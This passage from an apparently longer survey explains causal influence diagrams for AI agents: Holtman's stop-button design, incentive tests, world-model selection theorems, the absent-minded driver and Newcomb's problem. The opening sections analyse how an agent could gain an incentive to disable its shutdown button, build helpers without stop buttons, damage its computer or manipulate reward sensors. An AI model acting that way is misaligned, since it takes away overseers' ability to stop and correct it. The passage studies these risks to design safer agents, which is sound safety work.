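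Holtman distinguishes the agent in the planning world from the agent in the learning world. The reward function belongs to the planning world, where the button does not reduce reward. The agent in the learning world has no reward function of its own and performs the planning world's optimal action as long as the mode is "go". This is Holtman's reply to the objection that a sufficiently intelligent agent would notice that the button reduces its reward and remove it.

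The same mechanism stops the agent after a fixed running time, or when the expected utility of its planning world exceeds a chosen limit. The utility limit guards against a sudden increase in the agent's power. Because of the optimizer's curse, a planner with a poor model may overestimate what it can achieve and stop even though it has not become powerful. Underestimating would be worse, since the agent could then become powerful without stopping.

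### Testing for an incentive

Holtman claims that the agent has no *direct* incentive to prevent people from pressing the button. Everitt and colleagues provide a definition that makes such claims testable. There is an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable X if the agent can use its decision to affect X and thereby affect its utility. Formally, given the agent's observations pa, some action d must satisfy

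E[U_{X_d} | pa] ≠ E[U | pa]

under every optimal policy. The right-hand side is the expected utility when the agent follows its policy. On the left, X takes the value it would have had under action d, while everything else responds to the action the agent really takes. This comparison is a counterfactual in the strict sense, because both sides use the same background noise.

The definition applies to diagrams with one decision, so suppose the robot chooses only what to do in the first hour and then picks fruit whenever it can. X is whether the button still works after that hour. If the planning world includes the stop, the optimal choice is to disable the button, which is worth 9. If the robot spent the hour disabling the button but the button still worked afterwards, as it would have if the robot had picked fruit, the value would fall to 0.9 · 0.9 · 5.26, or about 4.26, so there is an instrumental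 control incentive on the button. If the planning world leaves out the stop, picking fruit is worth 10 whether or not the button works, so there is no such incentive.

The diagram alone is often enough to tell whether there is an instrumental control incentive on a variable X. Everitt and colleagues prove that some choice of functions for the diagram creates this incentive exactly when there is a directed path from the decision through X to a utility node. In the umbrella problem, the rain has value of control because the person would benefit from choosing the weather, but there is no instrumental control incentive on it because no path runs from the umbrella to the rain.

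Their main example is a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. The posts can change the user's opinions, which affect later clicks, so the system may have an incentive to shift those opinions in ways that produce more clicks. They propose rewarding the system for the clicks that a separate model of the original user predicts. This removes the path through the user's changed opinions, as long as the model's predictions don't already include the effect of earlier posts. Holtman also removes a path, but only in the planning world, so the button still has its real consequences.

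To apply the path test to Holtman's agent, we have to split the environment's state into the button and everything else, because the planning diagram has no separate node for the button and the state as a whole lies on a path to the rewards. After the split, the button has no path to the rewards only if it doesn't affect anything else that matters to them.

Holtman sees a remaining problem because "everything else" includes people. The agent's goal may depend on what people do, and people may behave differently depending on whether they can stop the agent. Controlling the button can then be useful to the agent for reasons unrelated to staying switched on, which Holtman calls an indirect incentive.

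Even ordinary cooperation can create one. Suppose the supervisors stop bringing empty crates after pressing the button because they expect the robot to have stopped. In the planner's model, the robot could then keep picking but would have nowhere to put the fruit. If the robot earns nothing without crates, the two choices are again worth 5.26 and 9, and the full incentive to disable the button returns.

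Everitt and colleagues note that the definition of an instrumental control incentive also leaves out side effects. The robot might block the button simply because the quickest route to the orchard passes in front of it. A planner that is indifferent to the button has no reason either to obstruct it or to keep it clear.

The learned model or random exploration might also lead the agent to damage the button by accident. The agent could also build a helper agent. Nothing in the planning world would reward it for giving the helper a stop button, and stopping the first agent might not stop the helper. Holtman describes the general problem of stopping such helpers as unsolved, and recommends several independent safety mechanisms because none can reduce the risk to zero.

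### The computation that chooses the action

The planning world contains the agent's actions but not the computation that chooses them. A function written above a decision node is a mathematical object, and no action in the diagram can alter it. But a real agent runs on a physical computer, which it could damage or reprogram.

Whether this omission is an error depends on whether we read the model as a *theory* or a *specification*. In Holtman's dice game, the score is the sum of the two dice. If someone throws two ones and records a score of 12, the model is false as a theory of the game, but as a specification it is still correct and the player has made a mistake. Holtman uses diagrams to specify agents, so a computer that altered its own policy function would violate the specification without showing it to be false.

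This answers the charge that the model is false, but engineers must still make the hardware comply with the specification. Holtman devotes a long section of the paper to protecting the computer from the agent. If the reward depends on a sensor signal, for example, the planning world may contain ways to change the signal without doing the work. Possible protections include capping the reward that any signal can produce and penalising intrusions into a zone around the computer.

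An agent could in principle learn about its own computation. Each entry in the record shows the agent's action in a given state, so a second learning function could use the record to predict the agent's policy. Holtman's agents never use such a prediction to build a planning world. Their ordinary model of the environment might still include some self-knowledge if the sensors reveal something about the computer.

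For example, a model could predict events from a simulation of the computer and ignore the action the planner supplies. It might fit the record perfectly, since the simulated computer would have chosen the recorded actions. But it would predict the same future for every candidate action, so the planner would have no basis for choosing between them. Holtman's requirement of good predictions for every state and action excludes this model for the same reason it excluded the tree that is standing no matter what one does.

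### Models that contain themselves

*Formulating Reductive Agency in Causal Models* (johnswentworth, 2020) considers a different way of drawing an agent, with its model inside the causal diagram. A cloud surrounds part of the diagram, and an arrow runs from the cloud to the agent's action node. The arrow means that the action depends on the *model* inside the cloud, including its prediction of the action's effects. The later events themselves do not affect the action, so the arrows form no loop. But the action node is also inside the cloud, so the model contains an agent with a copy of the same model, and so on without end.

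Suppose someone intervenes on the model so that felling the tree yields 15 instead of 5. A node that computes its action from the model switches to felling, because 15 is more than the 10 from harvesting forever, while an ordinary node with the fixed rule "harvest" continues to harvest.

Holtman's definition of an optimal policy has a similar structure, because the function above a decision node depends on a copy of the whole diagram. The candidate rule in that copy doesn't refer to any diagram, so the nesting ends there. The two-diagram method also allows the agent's model to differ from the world, whereas the cloud picture uses one model for both.

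johnswentworth asks how nodes with clouds could arise from ordinary parts. A partial answer uses a detector that lights up if one of many measurements of the same quantity is far from the others. The measurements normally agree, so the detector stays dark, but it usually lights up if someone sets one of them by hand. It therefore behaves as if it could read the diagram and notice a missing arrow, although it is an ordinary node that compares numbers. It isn't an agent in this sense, because it doesn't act within the part of the diagram that it monitors. There is still no general account of which ordinary models behave like models with agents in them.

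Self-prediction raises a further difficulty. If a program queries a perfect predictor about whether the program will output 1, and then does the opposite, no definite answer can be correct. A *reflective oracle* is a hypothetical device that avoids this contradiction by answering some questions at random. It answers whether a program outputs 1 with a probability above a given threshold, even if that program consults the same oracle. It must answer correctly when the probability is above or below the threshold, but it may answer at random when the two are equal.

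Suppose the contrary program queries the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above one half. The oracle can answer yes half the time and no half the time. The program then outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, the case where the oracle is allowed to answer randomly. No ordinary computer can implement such an oracle exactly, so its use is to show that a definition of a self-modelling agent is consistent.

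In one proposal of this kind, the agent receives a correct probability distribution over its observations, actions and payoffs. That distribution includes the agent's own behaviour, and the oracle makes this circular description consistent. The agent then assigns an expected payoff to each action, and the environment carries out the action with the highest expected payoff. With a small probability ε, it carries out a random action instead, so every action has some chance of occurring and the agent can work out what usually follows an action it would otherwise never take.

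The observation fully determines the relevant hidden facts, but in a code the agent doesn't know. The agent compares every possible way of decoding it and adopts the one with the highest expected payoff, calculated before any observation. A theorem shows that this agent achieves the best score possible when some actions are forced to be random. In an umbrella problem where a coded message reveals the weather, the best score without randomness would be 91, and a random action scores 70 on average. With a probability ε = 0.02 of a forced random action, the agent would score 0.98 · 91 + 0.02 · 70 = 90.58. The theorem doesn't extend to problems where the random actions themselves carry a penalty, because their occasional bad outcomes can make an action look dangerous even when choosing it deliberately would be safe.

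## An agent that stays optimal when its environment changes: what optimal behaviour reveals

An exact maximiser computes its policy from the probabilities in its diagram, but an agent can behave optimally without those probabilities or any other description of its environment.

In the umbrella problem, someone could follow the optimal rule by reading a card with one line for each forecast, "rain: take" and "dry: leave". The card doesn't list the probability of rain, the forecast's accuracy or the payoffs. Its owner may have computed the rule or copied it from a neighbour. The rule scores 82.6 either way, so acting optimally doesn't show that the owner computed the optimum.

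An outsider learns little about the weather by watching someone follow the card. If the forecast is right 80% of the time, the card's rule is optimal for any chance of rain between about 10% and 63%. The rule therefore remains optimal through some changes in climate, but only by luck. If the weather station began reversing its forecasts, the card's rule would become the worst of the four possible rules.

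*Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) defines agents roughly as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. The card doesn't meet this definition, because its two lines would stay the same even if the umbrella started to leak.

In 1970 Conant and Ashby published the "good regulator theorem", which people often cite as proof that any good controller of a system must have a model of it. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, point out that the theorem shows only that some optimal regulator is a deterministic function of the system's state, and that this function could be trivial. Their own theorem also requires the agent to remain optimal when someone changes its environment.

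### Changing the environment

Richens and Everitt use causal influence diagrams with one decision and one utility node, and make two assumptions. First, the decision does not affect any environment variable that influences the utility. They call such a decision *unmediated*. Taking an umbrella does not change the weather, so the umbrella problem qualifies, as do standard prediction tasks. The tree problem violates this assumption because felling the tree changes the state that determines later rewards. Second, no single policy is optimal for every probability distribution over the environment. They assume this because an agent with such a policy could ignore its environment.

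The environmental changes are *local interventions*, which replace a variable's value with one that depends only on the original value. Making every day wet is a local intervention, and so is reversing every forecast. A mixture carries out one intervention with probability q and another with probability 1 − q. The changes can also hide some of the agent's usual observations.

They chose local interventions to avoid assuming the causal graph they want to recover. A general soft intervention could make air pressure depend on rain, which would create a loop if rain already depended on pressure. A local intervention cannot create a loop in any graph.

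The agent knows which change has occurred and must respond without further training. For example, a doctor might move to a ward where every patient has received a certain treatment, and have to make good decisions from the first day. Richens and Everitt note that adapting to a known change is easier than adapting to an unknown one, so any knowledge needed for the first is also needed for the second.

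For almost all diagrams meeting the two assumptions, the optimal policies under all mixtures of local interventions provably determine the causal graph and the probabilities of every variable that influences the utility, including variables the agent never observes. "Almost all" means that if the diagram's probabilities and payoffs were drawn from any smooth distribution, an exception would have probability zero. Exceptions require a coincidence, such as two effects that cancel exactly.

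### Where the best action switches

The proof recovers these probabilities from the points at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose the person with the umbrella has no forecast, and the chance of rain is 60% when air pressure is low and 10% when it is high. An observer knows the payoffs (70 for taking the umbrella, and 100 or 0 for leaving it, depending on whether it rains) but does not know these probabilities or whether pressure affects rain.

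The observer considers a mixture of two environments. On a fraction q of days, someone forces the pressure low and lets the weather follow. On all other days, someone makes the weather dry. The person knows q but not which kind of day it is. Taking the umbrella is worth 70 whatever q is, and leaving it is worth 100 − 60q. The two are equal when q = 1/2, so an optimal person leaves the umbrella when q is below 1/2 and takes it when q is above 1/2.

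The observer sees only where the switch happens and works backwards. Let Δ be the unknown advantage of leaving the umbrella when the pressure is forced low. At the switching point both actions are equally good, so

½ · Δ + ½ · 30 = 0,

which gives Δ = −30. Leaving the umbrella is then worth 40, so the chance of rain under low pressure must be 60%. In general, the switch comes at

q = 1 / (1 − Δ/Δ₀),

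where Δ₀ is the difference between the two actions in the comparison environment. The observer can calculate Δ₀ from the payoffs alone.

When the pressure is forced high, leaving the umbrella is the better action, so the observer mixes such days with days that are certainly wet. The agent now switches at q = 7/9, so the observer infers an advantage of 20 for leaving and a 10% chance of rain. Since the two chances of rain differ, pressure must affect rain. If the observer had instead tested a barometer's needle, forcing it up or down would not have changed the chance of rain, and the observer would have concluded that the needle has no effect on rain.

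Next, the observer finds how often the pressure is naturally low. Suppose it is low on half of all days, so the overall chance of rain is 35%. Mixing ordinary days with certainly dry ones produces a switch at q = 6/7, and the observer calculates the 35% from that. Because 35% is halfway between 10% and 60%, the pressure must be low half the time. The proof works backwards from the utility in this way, one variable at a time, using the probabilities already found.

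A variable that affects the payoff only through the decision, such as the forecast, needs a different mixture. Suppose the person can again see a forecast that is right 80% of the time. On a fraction q of days, the weather is forced wet and the forecast responds as usual. On the rest, the weather is forced dry and the forecast is forced to say "rain". After a forecast of rain, the person should switch from leaving the umbrella to taking it when 0.8 · 70 · q = 30 · (1 − q), so q is about 0.35. If the forecast were right only half the time, the switch would come at about 0.46, so the switching point reveals the forecast's accuracy.

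To locate a switch, Richens and Everitt draw values of q at random and count how often each action is optimal. With 1,000 draws, the standard error for a switch at 1/2 is about 0.016. If the agent is exactly optimal and has only two actions, repeatedly halving the interval locates the switch to within 0.001 in ten queries.

### Agents that are nearly optimal

Real agents make mistakes, so Richens and Everitt also prove a version for agents whose regret is at most δ in every changed environment. The observer can then recover an approximate causal model. For small δ, the errors in its probabilities grow in proportion to δ. The observer may miss weak causal effects but does not add false ones.

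In the example with low pressure, an agent with a regret of at most 3 could switch anywhere between q = 0.45 and q = 0.55, because choosing the worse action in that range loses at most 3. The observer's estimate of the 60% chance of rain could therefore be from about 55% to 67%. Halving the permitted regret roughly halves this range. The estimate for high pressure could be from 6% to 14%, so the observer can still tell that pressure affects rain. If low pressure raised the chance of rain only from 10% to 12%, the observer could not detect the effect.

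Knowing that an agent meets a regret bound gives the observer no information if the bound is so loose that any behaviour would meet it. In the umbrella problem, a bound of 70 is this loose, because 70 is the largest possible regret, which comes from leaving the umbrella behind on a day that is certain to be wet. The card has this regret if the weather is forced to be wet and the forecast is forced to be "dry".

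Conversely, anyone with an accurate causal model can compute optimal policies for all soft interventions, and small errors in the model lead to proportionally small regret. The same model works for other payoffs that depend on the same variables. Someone who recovered the weather probabilities by watching umbrella decisions could use them to advise a farmer on when to water crops.

Richens and Everitt tested the recovery method on 1,000 randomly generated environments. Each environment had two hidden yes-or-no variables and a decision between two actions. The probabilities, the payoffs and the direction of the arrow between the variables were random. They simulated an imperfect agent that chose at random between the two actions whenever the worse one was within the regret bound. When the bound was 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two actions before any change to the environment,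 the method recovered the correct causal structure in about 90% of the environments, whereas random guessing would get the arrow's direction right half the time.

The experiment shows that an observer can extract a model from imperfect behaviour. Because the simulated agent's choices were computed from the true probabilities, the experiment does not show that any trained system behaves well enough for this to work.

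### Decisions that affect the environment

Richens and Everitt expected their result to extend to decisions that influence the environment. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, prove such an extension. Their earlier workshop paper, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, describes an algorithm for recovering the model in these cases.

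One of its examples is a sprinkler controlled by an AI agent. The agent knows the month, which affects the chance of rain. It is rewarded if the grass is wet and penalised for using the sprinkler. The observer again finds where the best action switches, but has to start with more information, namely the arrows around the decision and the probability tables for its direct effects. In the sprinkler example, the observer can recover how the month affects the rain, but must already know how the rain and the sprinkler together affect the grass.

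For repeated problems with hidden states, Ceriscioli and Mohan draw two consecutive periods in one diagram. They fix the decision rule for the first period and query the agent about its decision in the second, counting only the second period's reward. This lets them recover the transition function. The observer has to know the decision's direct effects within a period, but not its effects on the next period.

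This approach appears to work only if some relevant part of the state is hidden from the agent. An agent that sees everything its current reward depends on can choose the best action for this period without knowing how the state arose, so its choices contain no information about the transition function.

The algorithm also works with several agents if only one adapts and the others follow fixed policies. The observer treats the others' decisions as chance nodes and recovers the model from the adaptable agent alone. With that model, the observer can compute optimal policies for the other agents too. The workshop paper covers only exactly optimal agents. The algorithm's running time grows exponentially with the number of variables.

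### Many goals in one environment

An agent can also reveal a model of its environment by pursuing different goals while the environment stays the same. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves this for agents that accept goals written in linear temporal logic, a notation for conditions on sequences of events, such as "reach A, then B". The recovered model is the environment's transition function.

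An agent's choice between goals can be enough to reveal a probability. Suppose that each time the owner prunes a tree, it is healthy afterwards with probability 0.7. Before ten prunings, an agent has to commit to either the goal that at most k of them succeed or the goal that more than k do. An optimal agent chooses "more than k" when k is 6 or less, and "at most k" when k is 7 or more. An observer who sees this switch can infer that the probability of success is between about 65% and 74%. With a hundred prunings, the range narrows to between 69.4% and 70.4%.

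With only one pruning, the observer learns only that success is more likely than failure. This helps explain why *General agents contain world models* makes an exception for "myopic" agents, which care only about the immediate result of their action and can be optimal without learning the transition probabilities. Suppose the agent wants a healthy tree next year and can either prune it or spray it. The agent needs to know which treatment is more likely to work, but not how likely either one is to work. It could act optimally using a card that lists the better action for each state and target.

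Researchers call results like these *selection theorems*. A selection theorem shows that agents meeting some criterion must have some property, such as containing a world model, as *An Illustrated Summary of "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model"* explains. Work on these theorems has continued in 2026 with *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* and *What Capable Agents Must Know*, which concerns robust decisions under uncertainty.

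### What it means to contain a model

Richens and Everitt conclude that a robust agent must have learned a causal model, by which they mean that its policy is "informationally equivalent" to one. This policy is a function of both the agent's observations and the change in its environment. Anyone who has the whole function can answer the same causal questions as someone who has the model.

A longer card could meet this condition. It might say "if pressure is forced low on some days and the rest are dry, take the umbrella when the forced days make up more than half", and give the switching point of 7/9 for high pressure on another line. Together with the payoffs, these numbers encode the 60% and 10% chances of rain. But the card's owner could follow it without being able to predict rain, and reading it involves nothing like a simulation of the weather. The theorem is about the information in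 a policy, which need not be in a form the agent can use for anything else.

The theorem also doesn't require the agent to have learned the information itself. A designer could have computed the longer card and given it to the agent. To find out whether a trained system has a model in a usable form, researchers have to look inside it. Richens and Everitt discuss a 2022 study by Li and colleagues, who found a representation of the board inside a neural network trained to predict legal moves in the game Othello. When they altered this representation, the network's predictions changed to match the altered board, even for positions outside its training data.

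The theorem is stronger than older results that infer beliefs from behaviour. The statistician Leonard Savage showed that someone whose choices satisfy certain axioms of rationality acts as if maximising expected utility under some set of probabilities. Those probabilities may be wrong, since a person who is sure it will rain every day can satisfy the axioms even during a drought. An agent with low regret in Richens and Everitt's setting has to succeed in the actual environment, so the probabilities an observer recovers are approximately true.

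The observer needs to know what the agent is trying to achieve. An observer who wrongly thought that taking the umbrella was worth 60 instead of 70 would infer from the switch at q = 1/2 that the chance of rain under low pressure was 80%. In this example, the observer could detect the error by mixing certainly wet days with certainly dry ones. The person switches when 30% of days are wet, which is optimal if taking the umbrella is worth 70 but not if it is worth 60.

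The most demanding assumption is that the agent does well under *every* mixture of local interventions, including changes to variables it cannot see. With twenty yes-or-no variables, there are 524,288 ways to set all but one of them, and an observer who knows nothing about the graph cannot dismiss any of these settings as irrelevant. Richens and Everitt acknowledge that this is a large set of changes, and expect that agents robust to fewer changes would still reveal part of the causal model. For instance, the behaviour of someone who adapts well only to changes at the weather station might reveal the forecast's accuracy but not the effect of pressure on rain.

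Because the requirement is so strong, the theorem may be most useful for identifying agents that will fail. Suppose an agent has only passive records of pressure and rain, with the probabilities used above. These records are equally consistent with pressure affecting rain and with rain affecting pressure. If someone forces the pressure high in the first world, the chance of rain falls to 10% and the agent should leave the umbrella, which is worth 90. In the second, the chance of rain stays at 35% and the agent should take the umbrella, since leaving it is worth only 65. An agent that always takes the umbrella loses 20 in the first world, and one that always leaves it loses 5 in the second. More records of the same kind would not help the agent choose. It would need other knowledge about the weather, or data from days when an outside intervention changed the pressure or the rain.

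## The forgetful driver and Newcomb's problem: changing the rule or changing the act

In the umbrella problem, the decision rule governed a single act, so changing the rule in a helper copy was the same as changing the act. When one rule operates in several places, the two changes differ. In a helper copy, we can change the rule everywhere, or change only the act at one node and leave everything else alone. The best choice can depend on which kind of copy the agent compares.

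### Two exits that look the same

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a driver sitting in a bar, planning the trip home. The first exit from the highway leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0), the second leads home (payoff 4), and continuing past both leads to a motel (payoff 1). The exits look the same, and when the driver reaches one, they cannot remember whether they have already passed another.

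The diagram has a decision node for each exit, no information links, and a utility node that depends on both decisions. A driver who could tell the exits apart would continue at the first and leave at the second, for a payoff of 4. The forgetful driver has to use the same rule at both. Of the two deterministic rules, always leaving earns 0 and always continuing earns 1.

A random rule does better. If the driver continues with probability p at each exit, the trip ends at the motel with probability p² and at home with probability p(1 − p), so

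V(p) = p² + 4p(1 − p) = 4p − 3p².

The maximum expected payoff is 4/3, at p = 2/3. Even flipping a fair coin at each exit earns 1.25 on average. As with the three-year lease, randomising gives the driver some chance of acting differently at the two exits.

### A separate draw at each exit

The formula assumes that the driver makes a new random choice at each exit. Suppose the driver instead tosses a coin once, in the bar, and obeys the result at both exits. The driver then ends up at either the motel or the first exit, and earns at most 1. Game theorists call a policy *behavioural* if it makes an independent random choice at each decision, and *mixed* if it picks a deterministic policy at random at the start.

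The diagram can represent the behavioural policy only if each decision node has its own source of randomness. Extending the structural causal influence model to two decisions would provide this, because every node has an independent background variable. Holtman writes π* without the square brackets that mark a function involving chance, so under the definition as it stands, the driver always continues and gets a payoff of 1.

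An analyst can recover the 4/3 by adding the brackets, or by giving each decision node its own random signal that reads "continue" with probability 2/3. With the signals, there are four deterministic rules, as in the umbrella problem, and the best is to obey the signal.

Randomising had no advantage in the umbrella problem. Piccione and Rubinstein credit Isbell (1957) with the general result that a random rule can beat every deterministic one only if a single course of events can use the same entry of the rule twice. The driver's rule has one entry, and a single trip can use it twice, so the score contains p².

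### Reconsidering at the exit

Suppose the driver leaves the bar planning to continue at each exit with probability 2/3, and then reaches an exit. Every trip reaches the first exit and two thirds of trips reach the second, so over many trips, three out of every five exits reached are first exits. The driver therefore assigns probability 3/5 to being at the first exit.

With that belief fixed, the expected payoff of following a rule p from now on is

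3/5 · (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 · (4 − 3p).

This is largest at p = 1/3, so the driver now wants to leave more often than planned, although nothing unexpected has happened.

| Probability of continuing | Value in the bar | Value at an exit, with belief 3/5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2/3 | 1.33 | 1.60 |
| 1/3 | 1.00 | 1.80 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.60 |

A driver who reasons this way at every exit follows the rule 1/3 for the whole trip and earns 1 instead of 4/3. The new rule also makes the old belief wrong, since fewer trips now reach the second exit. Correcting the belief and optimising again turns any rule p into 2/3 − p/2. Repeating this gives 1/3, 1/2, 5/12 and so on, approaching 4/9. Piccione and Rubinstein find that this rule, which leaves with probability 5/9 and earns about 1.19, is the only one the driver would not want to revise.

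The calculation goes wrong because it combines two rules. It assumes that the driver used a probability of 2/3 at any earlier exit but will use 1/3 at this one and any later one. A driver without memory cannot do that, because the same reasoning would have applied at the earlier exit.

In the table, the plan is worth 4/3 in the bar but 8/5 at an exit, even though the driver was certain to reach an exit. The value rises because 8/5 is an average over exits, so each trip that reaches the second exit counts twice, and those trips earn 2 on average, compared with 4/3 for all trips. In a comment on the online post *The Absent-Minded Driver*, a reader points out this double counting and shows that maximising the average over exits would give a third answer, p ≈ 0.53.

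Both valuations are useful. *The Forgetful Passenger* (1997) describes a passenger who can buy a $30 lottery ticket that pays $100 if the car passes both exits. The car leaves the highway with probability 1/2 at each exit. At the start the ticket is worth $25, so the passenger should refuse it. But a forgetful passenger who buys a ticket at every exit gains $5 per trip on average, because the ticket sold at the second exit is worth $50. The average over exits is the right guide for bets offered at every exit, but the driver receives only one payoff per trip.

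In *The Absentminded Driver*, Schwarz (2008) traces the paradox to the driver's belief of 3/5. This belief corresponds to the "thirder" answer to the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which someone wakes once or twice depending on a coin toss and does not remember earlier awakenings. Thirders count every awakening equally, while "halfers" keep the original probability of each result of the toss and divide it among the awakenings that follow.

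A halfer would put the chance of being at the first exit at 2/3. If the driver holds that belief fixed and optimises again, the best probability of continuing still changes from 2/3 to 5/12. But if the belief varies with the rule under consideration, each rule has the same value at an exit as it had in the bar, and continuing with probability 2/3 remains best.

Piccione and Rubinstein show that halfers can lose money. Suppose a coin toss determines whether a road has one junction or two, and at every junction someone offers the driver a bet that wins $1.10 on the short road and loses $1 on the long one. A halfer accepts every time and loses $0.45 per trip on average.

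### Changing only the present act

In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) deny that there is a paradox. In their view, a driver at one exit controls only what happens there. The driver should therefore compare the possible acts at the current exit while holding the act at the other exit fixed at the planned probability of 2/3.

The driver assigns probability 3/5 to being at the first exit, so leaving has an expected payoff of 3/5 · 0 + 2/5 · 4 = 8/5. Continuing has an expected payoff of 3/5 · 2 + 2/5 · 1 = 8/5, because a driver who passes the first exit can expect 2 from the second. The driver is therefore indifferent and has no reason to abandon the plan.

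Piccione and Rubinstein prove that in any problem of this kind, an optimal rule passes the test of changing one act. The driver's problem shows why. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of continuing at the two exits. The score is then 4p₁ − 3p₁p₂. At the planned rule, raising p₁ alone increases the score at a rate of 2, and raising p₂ alone reduces it at the same rate. Changing the shared rule moves both probabilities together, so the effects cancel, as they must at a maximum. When only the current act changes, the effects are weighted by the driver's beliefs about which exit this is, and they cancel again.

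A rule can pass this test without being optimal. In the earlier game where two a's are worth 2 and two b's are worth 1, a player who expects to choose b the other time should choose b now, so always choosing b passes even though always choosing a is better. If the driver may not randomise, no rule passes. A driver who plans always to continue does better by leaving now, which is worth 2, and one who plans always to leave must be at the first exit and should continue. Even when the test works, the driver is indifferent between leaving and continuing, so the only reason to continue with probability 2/3 rather than any other is the plan made in the bar.

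Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) ask in their reply, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, why the driver should assume that a change of mind happens only once when the same circumstances may soon recur. They think it is reasonable to assume either that it happens once or that it will happen again, but that neither assumption is required. In the online post, the question is why the driver does not simply recompute the best plan at each exit and carry it out. This is the calculation in Holtman's helper copy, with randomising allowed. It does not use the probability of being at the first exit, which may be one reason why people resist it, according to the post.

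In *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, Gilboa argues that analysts should never draw the problem with two indistinguishable decisions on one path. He replaces the driver with two agents, either of whom may act first. The rule 2/3 is then an equilibrium, meaning that neither agent gains by changing alone. Piccione and Rubinstein object that this game has another equilibrium, in which one agent always leaves and the other always continues. Its average payoff is 2, more than any rule shared by both agents can achieve.

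Their reply also describes a driver who can change the whole rule partway through. A computer program chooses the action at each exit, then asks whether to keep the program or replace it for the rest of the trip, with no further questions. Suppose the program continues with probability 2/3 and its replacement with probability 1/3. Always choosing the replacement earns 1. Choosing it with probability n at each exit earns

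4/3 + n/3 − 2n²/3,

which reaches 1.375 at n = 1/4, more than the best plan without this option. The gain is real because a replacement made at the first exit is still in force at the second, so it works as a crude memory. An analyst would have to draw this option as extra decision nodes.

### Forgetting what one did, or whether one did anything

An ordinary diagram does not show whether two decision nodes share a rule. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Fox, MacDermott and colleagues, 2023) uses a *mechanised* graph, which gives every node an extra parent representing the function or probabilities that set its value. For a decision node, this parent is the decision rule. Each arrow from a rule to a decision represents an independent draw from that rule.

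An agent is *forgetful* if two of its decisions have separate rules and the later one is missing either the outcome of the earlier one or some information that was available then. An agent is *absent-minded*, like the driver, if one rule node has arrows to more than one decision. Two decisions can share a rule only if they have the same possible actions and inputs. Perfect recall rules this out, because a later decision is then always made with more information than an earlier one.

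Forgetting matters more when there are opponents. In one example, two players each choose heads or tails. One player, Bob, must submit his choice in advance and confirm it on the day, when he no longer remembers what he submitted. If his two choices differ, he loses automatically. Randomising separately each time means he sometimes forfeits, so he does better by always choosing heads or always choosing tails. But his opponent can exploit either fixed choice, so no pair of behavioural policies is an equilibrium. If Bob tosses a coin once and uses the result for both choices, an equilibrium exists.

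The single toss is the better way for Bob to randomise, but it gives the driver none of the advantage of randomising. Fox and colleagues prove that these diagrams always have a mixed equilibrium, and that they also have a behavioural one whenever every agent has sufficient recall, the condition that made backward induction work earlier.

They also treat an agent with a stationary policy in a repeated game as absent-minded, since the agent uses one rule at every step. By this definition, the tree owner with a shared rule is absent-minded about the year. A single fully informed agent who discounts future rewards and faces no end date loses nothing by using a stationary policy, but some games with several agents and no end date have no equilibrium in stationary policies.

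As with limited-memory diagrams, deciding whether one agent can beat a given score against opponents with fixed policies is NP-complete when the treewidth is bounded, and harder without that bound. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) also notes an older result by Koller and Megiddo that solving two-player zero-sum games is NP-hard if even one player has imperfect recall.

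### A predictor that reads the rule

The driver uses the rule twice, both times to make a decision. In Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, the agent uses the rule to decide, and a predictor uses it to predict that decision. A clear box contains $1,000, and a closed box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take the closed box alone or take both. The predictor, which is right 99% of the time, has already put the million in the closed box if and only if it predicted that the agent would take only that box.

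| | Predicted one box | Predicted both |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Take both | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

If we replace only the act, the prediction stays the same, so taking both boxes earns 1,000 more whichever prediction was made. The predictor also reads the rule, so replacing the rule changes the prediction too. On average, the rule "take one box" then earns 0.99 · 1,000,000 = 990,000, and the rule "take both" earns 0.99 · 1,000 + 0.01 · 1,001,000 = 11,000.

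Switching the rule from taking both boxes to taking one gains 980,000 through the prediction and loses 1,000 through the act, which gives the difference of 979,000. The gain is larger than the loss whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

The driver's two effects cancelled at the best rule, and the test of changing one act covered both because the driver might have been at either exit. In Newcomb's problem, an agent who asks only about the present act never considers its effect through the prediction. *absentminded driver*, a reference page on the driver's problem, makes the related comparison that imperfect memory alone links the driver's decisions, without an outside predictor.

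Changing only the present act favours taking one box, as changing the rule does, if the agent might be part of the prediction. Suppose the predictor runs the agent's rule once as a trial and then misreports the result 1% of the time. The agent cannot tell the trial from the real choice, considers them equally likely, and cares only about the real payoff. Taking one box instead of two gains an expected 980,000 if this is the trial and loses 1,000 if it is real, an average gain of 489,500.

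### The rule as a node

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, draw Newcomb's problem with a node Π for the agent's rule. One arrow runs from Π to the act D, and another runs from Π to the mechanism of the prediction. The prediction and the act both have arrows to the payoff U. With this drawing they can state three rival decision theories as different calculations on one graph:

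- Evidential decision theory maximises E[U | D = d, o], where o is what the agent has observed. Learning the act gives information about Π and so about the prediction, and the agent takes one box.
- Causal decision theory maximises E[U | do(D = d), o]. The intervention cuts the arrow from Π to D, so the act carries no information about the prediction, and the agent takes both boxes.
- Functional decision theory maximises E[U | do(Π = π)]. The intervention affects the payoff through both the act and the prediction, and the agent takes one box.

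Causal decision theorists argue that the money is already in the box or not, and that it seems bizarre to choose an action for anything other than its effects. The main reply from evidential decision theorists is that they almost always leave with a million, while causal decision theorists almost never do. Causal decision theorists can answer that the predictor rewards a disposition and that taking both boxes adds 1,000 whatever the agent's disposition. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) formalises causal decision theory as an intervention on an action node but rejects the theory as unsatisfactory. It expresses doubt that treating the action as an isolated node identifies the best choice.

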